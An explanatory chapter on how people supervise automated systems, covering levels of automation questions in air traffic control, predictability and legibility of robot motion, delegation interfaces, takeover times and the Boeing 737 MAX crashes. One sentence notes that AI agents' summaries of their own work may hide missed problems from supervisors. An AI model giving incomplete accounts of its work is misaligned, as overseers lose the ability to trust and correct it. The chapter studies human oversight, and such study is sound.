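### Consulting an air traffic controller

The fighter display leaves the pilot to look for more detail. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, addresses the opposite situation, in which automation reaches the limit of its autonomy and needs a person's help. Their design sends an air traffic controller a question at the level at which the controller is already working. A sudden handover would force the controller to understand both the problem and what the automation had been doing about it.

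To define that level, they use the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson developed to describe how people and machines control a process over time. Rasmussen's hierarchy describes the system under control, while this framework describes the activity of controlling it:

| Level | Example in air traffic control |
| --- | --- |
| 6. Frames | Keep traffic in this airspace safe and efficient |
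| 5. Effects | Keep aircraft a set distance apart and minimise delay |
| 4. Values | Weigh a shorter route against a safety rule |
| 3. Generic | Make a plan to turn an aircraft |
| 2. Implementations | Carry out the plan within its constraints |
| 1. Physical | Read an aircraft's position on the radar screen |

Analysts draw the six levels as parallel lines, like a musical score, with time running from left to right. Dots mark the moments when a person or machine perceives something, decides or acts. Several stacked scores show who is working at which level at the same time.

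In the test case, flights SAS123 and KLM456 are on course to pass closer than the minimum separation of five nautical miles. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but that would bring it too close to the next controller's sector. Aircraft normally stay 2.5 miles from such a border, so that aircraft on opposite sides are at least five miles apart. A left turn would obey the rule but make the flight longer. The automation has no authority to arrange an exception with the neighbouring controller.

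A message at level 3 would offer the controller a choice between turning SAS123 left or right. The controller would have to study the positions and routes, work out what each turn would mean and compare the results with the goals. The message at level 5 shows that the best solution takes SAS123 1.7 miles closer to the border than the rule allows, shows no conflicting traffic in the next sector, and prompts the controller to answer whether that is acceptable. The controller only has to decide whether to seek permission from the neighbour. The automation then turns the aircraft right if the answer is yes and left if it is no.

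To time its question, the automation first calculates the latest moment at which an answer would still be useful. It must ask early enough to give the controller a fixed, known minimum time to respond, but no earlier than a limit the controller can set. Within this window, it uses eye tracking and the controller's activity on the system to find a convenient moment. If there is none, it turns the aircraft left without asking. This method is meant for situations in which a missed question adds some miles to the flight but does not make it less safe. Critical situations still need alarms and backup systems.

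Nylin and colleagues scripted the traffic in a real-time simulator and analysed it with the scores, but did not test the design with controllers. They make a good case that the level 5 message requires less work. They also conclude that controllers would not need to monitor the automation to be ready to take over. This is harder to accept because it depends on the automation detecting when it needs help, and the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 reached its limit without alerting the crew.

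### Who chooses the level

Nylin and colleagues want designers to fix the level of the automation's questions in advance, because they expect a controller to work at a fairly constant level and know of no way for the software to detect a change of level as it happens. A fixed level also lets the controller know what kind of question to expect. The designers of the fighter display decide what is always visible but let the pilot decide when to look further.

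The argument for starting with a high-level view is that supervisors' work is moving toward that level. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems about the tasks of future supervisors. They expect these supervisors to monitor the goals and status of missions, whereas today's operators monitor vehicles and sensors. They also found that current displays do not meet even today's needs. But the experts were describing a job that did not yet exist, and supervisors who mostly think about missions will sometimes have to deal with a single component, such as a propeller.

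Supervisors therefore need to be able to see the system in more detail. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop that included Rasmussen and Woods, concluded that a human supervisor must always be able to set subgoals. A supervisor who can see only the overall goal has little basis for setting them.

Supervising at too low a level takes extra time, and supervising at too high a level can lead the supervisor to approve a mistake. In the level 5 message, the automation tells the air traffic controller that it has detected no conflicting traffic in the next sector. The message would be the same if the automation had missed an aircraft. With a limit of 2.5 miles, SAS123 would pass 0.8 miles from the border, and an aircraft keeping the normal distance on the other side could be only 3.3 miles away. The controller can still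 look at the radar, and the neighbouring controller may know about the other aircraft, but the message gives neither of them a particular reason to check. Summaries that AI agents write about their own work carry a similar risk.

On the survey vessel, a message that the motor current is 80 per cent too high would be accurate, but the operator might spend most of the eight minutes before the vessel reaches the shipping lane working out what it means. If the message said that the patch will be finished late and offered to give the remaining lines to another vessel, the operator might quickly accept and turn to other work while the vessel drifts into the lane. A more useful message would report that propulsion is failing and that the vessel will reach the shipping lane in eight minutes, with a link to the motor and propeller readings.

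## Predictability: knowing what the system will do next

The operator needs predictions because every command takes time to work, and the vessel keeps moving in the meantime. The warning that a vessel will reach the shipping lane in eight minutes is one such prediction.

Under the definition used by Johnson and colleagues, a machine is predictable only if people can rely on its actions when planning their own. Whether they can depends partly on what they know. When a survey vessel approaches a fishing boat, for example, the programmer who wrote the avoidance software expects the vessel to turn right because the software is written to favor right turns. An operator with two seasons' experience expects the same turn, having seen it many times. The skipper of the fishing boat, who has never met such a vessel, can only guess.

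Predictability is a relation between a system and a particular observer. To describe it fully, a designer also has to state what the observer needs to foresee, how far ahead, how accurately and in what conditions. For example, "In winds below 20 knots, a trained operator can tell to within 100 metres where the vessel will be in ten minutes" is a testable claim. The time span matters as much as the accuracy, because an operator who needs ten minutes to diagnose a fault and respond gains little from an accurate forecast of the next two minutes.

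Johnson and colleagues mention agreements made in advance and models of the machine as ways people form expectations. A model can be as simple as an interface element that people learn in training. If the vessel flashed a light two minutes before every turn, a skipper who knew the signal could predict the turn without knowing anything about the software.

### Reliability, determinism and understanding

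Reliability is about how often a system fails, while predictability is about whether people can tell what it will do in a particular situation. One survey vessel might fail on five lines in every hundred, always the ones that cross the strongest tidal current. Another might fail on only two, but nobody can tell in advance which two. The second vessel is more reliable, but the first is more predictable and may be easier to supervise, because the operator can schedule those lines for slack water.

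IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* argues that people did not need to define predictability until the usual engineering standards of reliability were no longer enough for increasingly autonomous machines. It adds that predictability comes in degrees, because nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable.

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input and starting state, but it can still surprise an observer who cannot see the exact input. Suppose a program turns a vessel left if another boat's bearing is 10.0 degrees or more and right if it is less, while the operator's console rounds bearings to the nearest degree. The console shows bearings of 9.6 and 10.2 degrees as 10, but the vessel turns right for the first and left for the second. A program that uses random numbers can still be predictable in the respect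 that matters. If a vessel surveys its lines in random order but always finishes by six, the person who books its berth can rely on that time.

Knowing what a machine will do is also different from knowing why. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the widely held view that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A system can meet either condition without the other. An operator may know from experience that a vessel circles once after every restart but not know why. The same operator may fully understand the rules for giving way but be unable to predict when the vessel will turn, because that depends on what the fishing boat does.

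### Expecting the win but not the move

A weak chess player who faces Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can be almost certain of losing but cannot predict the program's next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why. A player who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much more intelligent than himself.

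Arbital separates the two kinds of prediction with a thought experiment. In each position, the weak player estimates the probability that Deep Blue will choose each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

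The player should also respond differently to an unexpected move depending on which program made it. Deep Blue has probably found something better than the player could see, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

When a vessel makes an unexpected turn, its supervisor has to work out whether it has found a better route or its navigation has failed. A good record is some reason to trust the vessel, but only if present conditions resemble those in which it performed well and it is still pursuing the goal the supervisor intended.

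For some decisions, the supervisor needs to predict only the outcome. An operator planning tomorrow's work has to know whether the survey vessel will finish its patch tonight, but not the order in which it will sail the lines. The next move matters when other people share the space, when a step is hard to undo, or when the supervisor has to notice trouble before the outcome arrives. In chess only the result counts, but a survey vessel that finishes on time has still done its job badly if it forced a fishing boat to cut its nets.

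### Predictable motion and legible motion

The skipper of the fishing boat also does not know where the vessel is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) treats this as a separate problem. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

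Predictability can conflict with legibility, which is how easily an observer can infer a robot's goal from its motion. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the two to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual hand, as anyone who knows them would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the page.

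Their mathematics starts from a cost, C, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. If ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a path, then C[ξ] is its cost, and the observer expects the cheapest path from the start to the known goal. The predictability score falls as the cost rises:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The score is 1 for a path with zero cost and approaches 0 as the cost grows.

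Legibility depends on what the observer believes along the way:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | ξ up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G\* is the robot's true goal, and P(G\* | ξ up to t) is the probability the observer assigns to it after watching the path until time t. The weight f(t) makes early moments count more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The formula integrates the weighted probabilities over the movement and divides by the total weight, which gives an average between 0 and 1.

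To calculate the probability of a goal G, they assume that the observer asks how efficient the path so far would be as a way of getting there:

P(G | ξ up to t) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[ξ up to t] − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

S is the robot's starting position and Q is its position at time t. V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from S to G. P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to goal G before the robot moved, and Z scales the probabilities of all the goals so that they add up to 1.

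Suppose a survey vessel can go to either of two patches, each 5 kilometres from its starting point. The eastern patch is 3 kilometres east and 4 north, and the western patch is 3 west and 4 north. The observer initially thinks both are equally likely and expects short routes, with a penalty of 1 per kilometre. The vessel is going to the eastern patch. It can sail there directly, or go 3 kilometres due east and then 4 north, a trip of 7 kilometres.

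After a quarter of the direct route, the vessel is 3.75 kilometres from the eastern patch and 4.80 from the western one. The distance already sailed is the same whichever patch it is heading for, so it cancels out, and so does the 5 kilometres from the start:

P(east) = exp(−3.75) / (exp(−3.75) + exp(−4.80)) = 0.74

The same calculation at three points on each route gives:

| Part of the trip completed | P(east), direct route | P(east), eastward detour |
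| --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| One half | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Three quarters | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With f(t) = T − t, these three moments are weighted 3 : 2 : 1, which gives the direct route a legibility of about 0.84 and the detour about 0.93. But the detour's predictability score is exp(−7) instead of exp(−5), about seven times lower. An operator who had sent the vessel east would wonder why it was going the long way round, while a skipper who did not know where it was going could work that out more easily from the detour.

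Sailors already make this trade-off. Under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, a vessel avoiding another should, where circumstances allow, change course by enough for the other crew to notice, and should avoid a series of small changes. A single large turn may be longer than necessary, but it makes the crew's intention clear.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the scores on 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects placed close together. Some drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

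People rated the paths designed to be predictable 0.8 points higher on average. On a measure that rewarded early correct guesses, viewers of the legible paths scored 6.75 and viewers of the predictable paths 5.73. Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in each case.

The results for predictability also differed between the three characters. They were clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa count the person as a success too, but they report a *p*-value of 0.28 for that comparison, which would not normally count as evidence of a difference. With HERB, viewers found the exaggerated path at least as predictable as the direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the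 other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. This is a problem for the formula, which depends on knowing what the observer expects.

Exaggerating a movement makes it more legible only up to a point. In another experiment, the researchers compared seven limits on how exaggerated the dot's path could be, using 297 responses. Legibility improved as the limit rose to 40, then levelled off. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the path with a limit of 320 were more inclined to think the dot was going to neither object than those who saw the path with a limit of 40.

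Johnson and colleagues note this distinction but use "predictability" for both properties to keep their framework simple. That is reasonable for a list of requirements, as long as designers remember that bystanders may not know the goal.

### Predictability against accuracy

Designers often have to choose between a simple rule that people can predict and a learned program that is right more often but harder to predict. Researchers first studied this choice in office software whose menus and toolbars rearranged themselves to suit the user.

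Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, had 27 students make long series of menu selections. Each menu had a separate top section with four items. In one version these items never changed, in another the software chose them from the student's recent and frequent selections, and in a third the students chose them. Students were significantly faster with the fixed menu than with the one the software rearranged, and most preferred choosing the items themselves. The fixed menu had another advantage besides predictability, because the researchers had filled its top section with the items the task would require most often.

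*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that varied predictability and accuracy separately. Twenty-three people had to find and click a series of buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word, which had an extra toolbar holding copies of eight buttons. In the predictable version these were the eight the person had used most recently, and in the unpredictable version they changed at random. To vary accuracy, the researchers arranged the sequence so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50 or 70 per cent of the time.

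| | Random, 50% | Predictable, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the task (seconds) | 196 | 199 | 176 | 177 |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| "Frustrating" (1 to 7) | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| "In control" (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |

Greater accuracy saved about 20 seconds, while greater predictability made no measurable difference to speed. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use of the toolbar, and were surprised that it did not. Greater predictability made people feel more in control, by about as much as greater accuracy did.

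When the toolbar showed the wrong buttons, the user had only glanced at the corner of the screen, and the original buttons were always in their usual places. Under those conditions, it makes sense to prefer the more accurate program. The experiment is a poor guide to machines whose unexpected actions can do damage before anyone reacts.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play an online game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, the player could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

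These payments make foresight very valuable. If Marvin is right about 80 objects in 100, a player who always accepts ends up with nothing:

80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents

A player who knows that Marvin is wrong about small circles and right about everything else can press the button for the 20 small circles and earn 4 cents on each of the other 80, for a total of 320 cents. Marvin's accuracy is the same in both cases.

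Bansal and colleagues varied the pattern of errors, with 25 players in each condition. Players earned more when one short rule described the errors than when it took two. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more rules to consider. The rule was harder to learn when Marvin erred on only some of the objects that fitted it. When Marvin also made occasional errors on other objects, the share of players who made the best choice stayed near 50 per cent, even with practice.

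The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who tried but could not find the rule, so the study may exaggerate how easily people learn a rule. The comparison between patterns is more convincing than the absolute scores.

Marvin is much simpler than a language model. A player can describe an object by its size, shape and colour, but a question to a language model has no short list of features, and rewording it can change the answer, so it is harder to find a rule for the model's errors. Research on such errors is still at an early stage. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in July by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that few earlier studies had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with the AI.

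### When a better model makes a worse partner

When a developer updates a system, what people have learned about it can become wrong. In an earlier study, Bansal and colleagues found that an update can make an AI more accurate but cause the person and the AI to perform worse together.

The payments in the Marvin game show how this happens. Suppose an update makes Marvin right about 90 objects in 100 instead of 80. It now judges all the small circles correctly but is wrong about ten large squares that it used to get right. A player who has learned the old rule still presses the button for the 20 small circles and accepts the other 80 answers, of which ten are now wrong:

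70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents

The player used to earn 320. In time the player may discover the large squares, but a doctor or a ship's operator might learn about the change from an accident.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. Developers can raise it by imposing an extra penalty during training for errors the old version did not make, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to limit that loss by fitting the update to each user, since an error matters less to someone who never encounters the case. The gains varied widely between users. In one of its tests, the "users" were groups in a dataset, such as "Husband" and "Unmarried".

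Compatibility would be a reason to tell a survey fleet's operators which situations an update handles differently, as well as how much better the new version is overall. An operator who has learned that the vessels always turn right needs to know if some will now turn left.

### Technical and operational predictability

In debates on autonomous weapons, experts distinguish technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as well as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if the people who use it can anticipate its individual actions on a particular mission. A drone that searches a valley for armoured vehicles and recognises them 95 per cent of the time, as it did in trials, is technically predictable. But a commander who does not know where the vehicles are cannot say where the drone will fly or what it will find.

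More testing helps a commander predict a drone's average performance, but the commander also needs to know how it will perform in the valley. Governments have not agreed how much of either kind of predictability to require. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, describes continuing ambiguity about what "predictable" means for an intelligent system and how anyone could measure and enforce a threshold.

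Tests provide evidence about a system's behaviour only in conditions like those tested. If a survey vessel passes 1,000 other boats without a collision, we can be 95 per cent confident that its collision rate is below about 3 in 1,000 encounters. This calculation assumes that future encounters will be like past ones, so it does not apply to a foggy night if all 1,000 took place in daylight.

Holland Michel (2021) concludes in *Known Unknowns* that, because of data problems, autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the real world as they did in testing. He calls the resulting failures inevitable and impossible to anticipate, and adds in UNIDIR's announcement that this makes autonomous systems unique among complex weapons. "Impossible to anticipate" is too strong if it covers every kind of failure. An operator may be unable to predict when a vessel's radar will miss a boat,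 but can expect more misses in high waves and keep the vessel in harbour. In 2025, UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* still listed the quality, availability and biases of data among the causes of unpredictable outcomes.

If a system keeps learning after its release, its behaviour can drift away from both the test results and the operator's experience. Automation that changes how much help it gives is also hard to predict. Even if each change is an improvement, the operator has to keep relearning what to expect.

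Machines that are individually predictable can also surprise people when they interact. Suppose four vessels approach the same point from north, south, east and west, and each follows the rule that it must wait for any vessel on its right. Each has a vessel on its right, so all four stop and none can move first. An operator who had tested the rule only on pairs of vessels would not have seen this deadlock.

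### Predictable bounds on unpredictable moves

Requiring predictability can seem to rule out the abilities that make an autonomous system worth having. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that the programmers of a superhuman chess program have to give up predicting its exact moves unaided. Similarly, if the operator of a survey vessel could foresee its every turn, the operator could have written down the route beforehand, and the planning software would add little except speed.

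The argument applies to individual moves, but people can often rely on limits to a system's behaviour instead of predicting each move. A chess program may find a move that nobody has thought of, but it will not move a bishop straight up the board. A designer can let a vessel choose its route while requiring it to stay inside its patch, keep at least 200 metres from other boats and return before its battery falls below 20 per cent. A skipper who knows that the vessel never leaves its patch can fish next to that patch without knowing the vessel's route.

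Limits may rule out some of the best actions. If the quickest safe route around a storm crosses the next patch, a vessel confined to its own patch will take longer or give up. Very wide limits avoid this problem but give other people less to rely on. How wide the limits should be depends on what those people need for their plans and on whether the supervisor can stop the vessel if it does something alarming within them.

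A limit is also only as dependable as the means of enforcing it. The rule that a vessel stays inside its patch assumes that it can steer, and weed around the propeller can break it. A limit on speed holds in more situations. If the vessel cannot exceed five knots through the water and the current runs at one knot, then, leaving the wind aside, the farthest it can travel in eight minutes is:

(5 + 1) × 8 / 60 = 0.8 nautical miles

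People can keep other boats out of that circle without knowing what the vessel is trying to do or whether its software is working.

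## Directability: being able to change what the system does

A speed limit lets other people keep out of a vessel's way, but somebody must still be able to change the vessel's goals, plans or actions in time to affect the outcome. Johnson and colleagues define directability to include explicit commands, such as assigning a task, and subtler influences, such as a suggestion or a warning. By that definition, a vessel directs its operator when it sounds a low-battery alarm.

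Delegation creates the need for directability. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe route and so needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, an operator who hands the steering to a computer no longer has to move the rudder, but must be able to tell the computer where to go.

Like predictability, directability depends on who is involved. The operator ashore may be able to send a vessel home within 20 seconds, while the skipper of a fishing boat 100 metres away can only radio the operator and ask them to act.

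### Ways to direct a machine

An operator can intervene in a survey vessel's work in at least eight ways:

| Form | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Stop | Cut the engine |
| Veto | Cancel a turn that the vessel has announced |
| Approve | Let the vessel enter the next patch |
| Correct a step | Steer 20 degrees further to the right around a boat |
| Change the plan | Survey the northern lines first |
| Change the goal | Abandon the map and search for a missing kayaker |
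| Set a standing limit | Never come within 200 metres of another boat |
| Supply information | Mark a fishing net that the vessel's sensors cannot detect |

An operator needs to know little to issue a stop command, but the command doesn't specify what the vessel should do instead. A standing limit works even when nobody is watching, but someone has to think of it beforehand. When the operator tells the vessel about a net, the vessel determines its own response, so the operator has to be able to predict whether it will go around the net or abandon the line.

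Some machines ask their operators for direction. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot, built by Terrence Fong, that asked questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?" If the operator did not answer in time, the robot made the decision itself.

The right to approve gives little control to a person who follows whatever the machine suggests. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which enemy unit to attack on a simulated battlefield. Correct recommendations made their decisions faster and more accurate. When a recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply, whether the software offered one choice, three choices or a ranked list. Accuracy did not fall when the software only listed the options with the relevant facts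 and left people to judge them. The drop was larger when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, probably because people relied on it more.

### Delegating tasks, authority and resources

A manager can tell an assistant "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday", or specify the airline, the hotel and the hire car. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) uses a similar example to separate three things that a supervisor decides when delegating: how abstract the task is, how much authority the subordinate has, and which resources the subordinate may use. An assistant who can spend $5,000 without asking has more freedom than one who needs permission above $100, even if both are booking the same trip. Miller calls the range of possible arrangements a delegation space.

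Miller's example of a task is "Overfly target", which sends a drone to photograph a place. It is a play, a named task that the software can break down into steps, as a sports team does when its captain calls a move. The steps include getting a drone into the air, flying to the target and photographing it. Flying to the target breaks down further into flights between waypoints. The operator can call the whole play and let the software choose the aircraft and route, command one step at a time, or set each waypoint by hand.

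For each task, the supervisor also chooses one of seven levels of authority:

| Authority | What the subordinate may do |
| --- | --- |
| Full | Decide and act without reporting |
| Inform | Decide and act, but report to the supervisor, who cannot override |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in |
| Approval | Make a plan, but wait for permission to carry it out |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan; the supervisor decides, and also chooses who carries it out |
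| Monitor | Watch the supervisor work and offer criticism |
| None | Nothing, because the supervisor has not delegated the task |

The levels resemble Sheridan's scale, but Miller lets them vary within a single mission. A drone might need approval to take off, have full authority over its route, and only recommend when to take the photograph. The levels also apply to resources, so the software might use a company's own drone freely but have to ask before borrowing one from the battalion.

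Standing rules can limit these levels of authority. If a military rule requires a human to approve every weapon release, no play that includes this step can give the software more than approval authority over it. Other tasks happen too fast for a human to approve. If nobody can inspect individual flight-control commands in time, the software needs full or inform authority over them.

The supervisor and the machine also need to use the same definition of a task. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation delegation interfaces* argues that they must share a model of how large tasks break down into smaller ones. If the operator assumes "Overfly target" includes the flight home but the software's definition leaves it out, the drone may circle over the target until its fuel runs low.

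### Experiments with plays

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Automated plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. People did best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, although this slightly increased their workload. In the third experiment, which compared eight interfaces, the flexible ones helped people supervise four robots but not eight.

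Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested plays with six pairs of people who shared three or five simulated drones. One partner watched a building downtown and the other a suburban road. They marked civilian vehicles, tracked military ones, attacked any that acquired a gun and answered chat messages. The pairs flew eight-minute missions under manual control, with tools for managing the cameras, and with three plays. One play aimed the cameras at an armed vehicle and readied the weapon, but a person still had to fire it.

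| | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in attacking armed vehicles | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack, downtown | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays halved the time to attack downtown and made people more accurate at marking civilians. Overall scores were not significantly higher with plays than with manual control, but with only six pairs the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Workload ratings did not differ either. Participants rated the tools and the plays equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, although they scored worst with the tools. The participants were young men who played video games at least ten hours a week and had no military experience, so trained operators might use either aid differently.

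*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that one operator using a later prototype could manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base by using plays. Together with RoboFlag, this suggests that the number of vehicles a person can direct depends heavily on how much planning the software does between commands.

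### The time available to intervene

A command is useful only if it takes effect before the harm does. The operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send the command, and the machine then has to respond:

notice + understand + decide + command + take effect < time to harm

Suppose a survey vessel is heading for an anchored fishing boat that it has failed to detect. The boat is a quarter of a nautical mile ahead and the vessel is making five knots, so they will collide in three minutes:

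0.25 / 5 = 0.05 hours = 180 seconds

An attentive operator has a minute to spare. An operator who is studying another vessel's motor takes longer to notice the danger and to work out what is happening, and the vessel hits the boat five seconds before it would have turned clear:

| Step | Attentive operator | Distracted operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 20 s | 70 s |
| Understand | 30 s | 45 s |
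| Decide | 15 s | 15 s |
| Send the command | 10 s | 10 s |
| Vessel turns clear | 45 s | 45 s |
| Total | 120 s | 185 s |

Communication delay can use up even the attentive operator's spare minute. If the satellite link delays every message by 30 seconds, the picture of the fishing boat and the command to turn each arrive 30 seconds late. This raises the total to 180 seconds, so the vessel hits the boat.

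Designers can shorten the steps or delay the harm. An alarm that cut the distracted operator's noticing time to ten seconds would reduce the total to 125 seconds. If the vessel instead halved its speed whenever its sensors became unreliable, the operator would have six minutes to respond, although a slow vessel also turns less readily. Either way, the available time has to be enough for slow responses as well as average ones, because the slow responses are the ones that lead to collisions.

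Researchers have measured these times most often in cars that drive themselves until they need the driver. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a count of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds when nothing was urgent. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review that found people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 810 metres in that time. These figures do not all measure the same thing, since a driver can take the wheel long before understanding the traffic.

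Keeping the driver steering is one way to avoid a slow takeover. In shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's corrections through the wheel. In traded control, they take turns. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated the two for ten years in front of their students, with one arguing that shared control lets drivers catch errors and another that traded control is the better route to road safety. They eventually agreed that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. Shared control does little for an operator ashore who is responsible for four vessels, because one person cannot steer them all at once.

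### Why control needs all three properties

The timing condition also shows how directability depends on observability and predictability. The argument that control requires all three has four premises:

1. A supervisor controls a machine only if they can reliably correct its course when it would otherwise lead to a bad result.
2. To choose a suitable correction, the supervisor has to know what is happening, so the machine has to be observable.
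3. A correction takes time to work, so the supervisor has to choose one that will suit the situation when it takes effect. This requires predictability.
4. The choice makes a difference only if the machine responds to it, so the machine has to be directable.

If the premises are true, a supervisor whose machine lacks observability, predictability or directability may get a good result but does not control the machine.

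Without directability, a supervisor can watch a system but not change what it does. If the link to a vessel carries data but no commands, an operator who sees the vessel heading towards a fishing boat cannot steer it away and can only telephone the coastguard. Saghafian and colleagues likewise require an overseer to have enough knowledge to understand the system and the causal power to intervene.

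Without observability, the supervisor has to guess. If the display freezes while commands still get through, the operator can turn the vessel right but does not know whether the other boat is to its left or right. The captain of China Airlines Flight 006 could switch off the autopilot, but did so without realising how much correction it was applying.

Losing predictability is less obviously fatal, because the supervisor can still see the machine and command it. Suppose a vessel is 10 metres to the right of its line. Once a minute, the operator looks at the display and orders a sideways shift that would cancel the error. The vessel needs a minute to process each order and another minute to carry it out. If *x*ₙ is its distance from the line at minute *n*, then:

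*x*ₙ₊₂ = *x*ₙ₊₁ − *x*ₙ

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metres to the right of the line | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The vessel swings from side to side indefinitely. Each order would have been right when the operator looked at the display, but it arrives too late. An operator who could predict the vessel's response would know at minute 1 that a correction was already on its way and would send no further orders. The vessel would reach its line at minute 2 and stay there.

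The second premise is the easiest to dispute because people rely on many machines they never watch, but they cannot tell from a machine's good record when its current task is going wrong. The argument does not specify how much observability, predictability and directability a task requires. A slow machine in an empty sea needs less of all three than a fast one in a crowded harbour. The three are not sufficient either, since the supervisor also needs skill, time and permission to act.

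### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high.

MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, at 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.3 seconds, or up to 2.5 degrees in all. The pilots could counter it with electric switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again after five seconds if the sensor reading was still high.

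In its final report on the Lion Air crash (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found weaknesses in all three properties. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft. Other warnings, including a shaking control column, divided the crew's attention. Pilots who did not know that MCAS existed could hardly predict that it would resume after each correction. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

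The crew did have an effective control. Two switches on the centre console cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before, the same aircraft had developed the same fault, and a different crew had used the switches and landed safely. That crew had a third pilot travelling in the cockpit who could help work out the problem.

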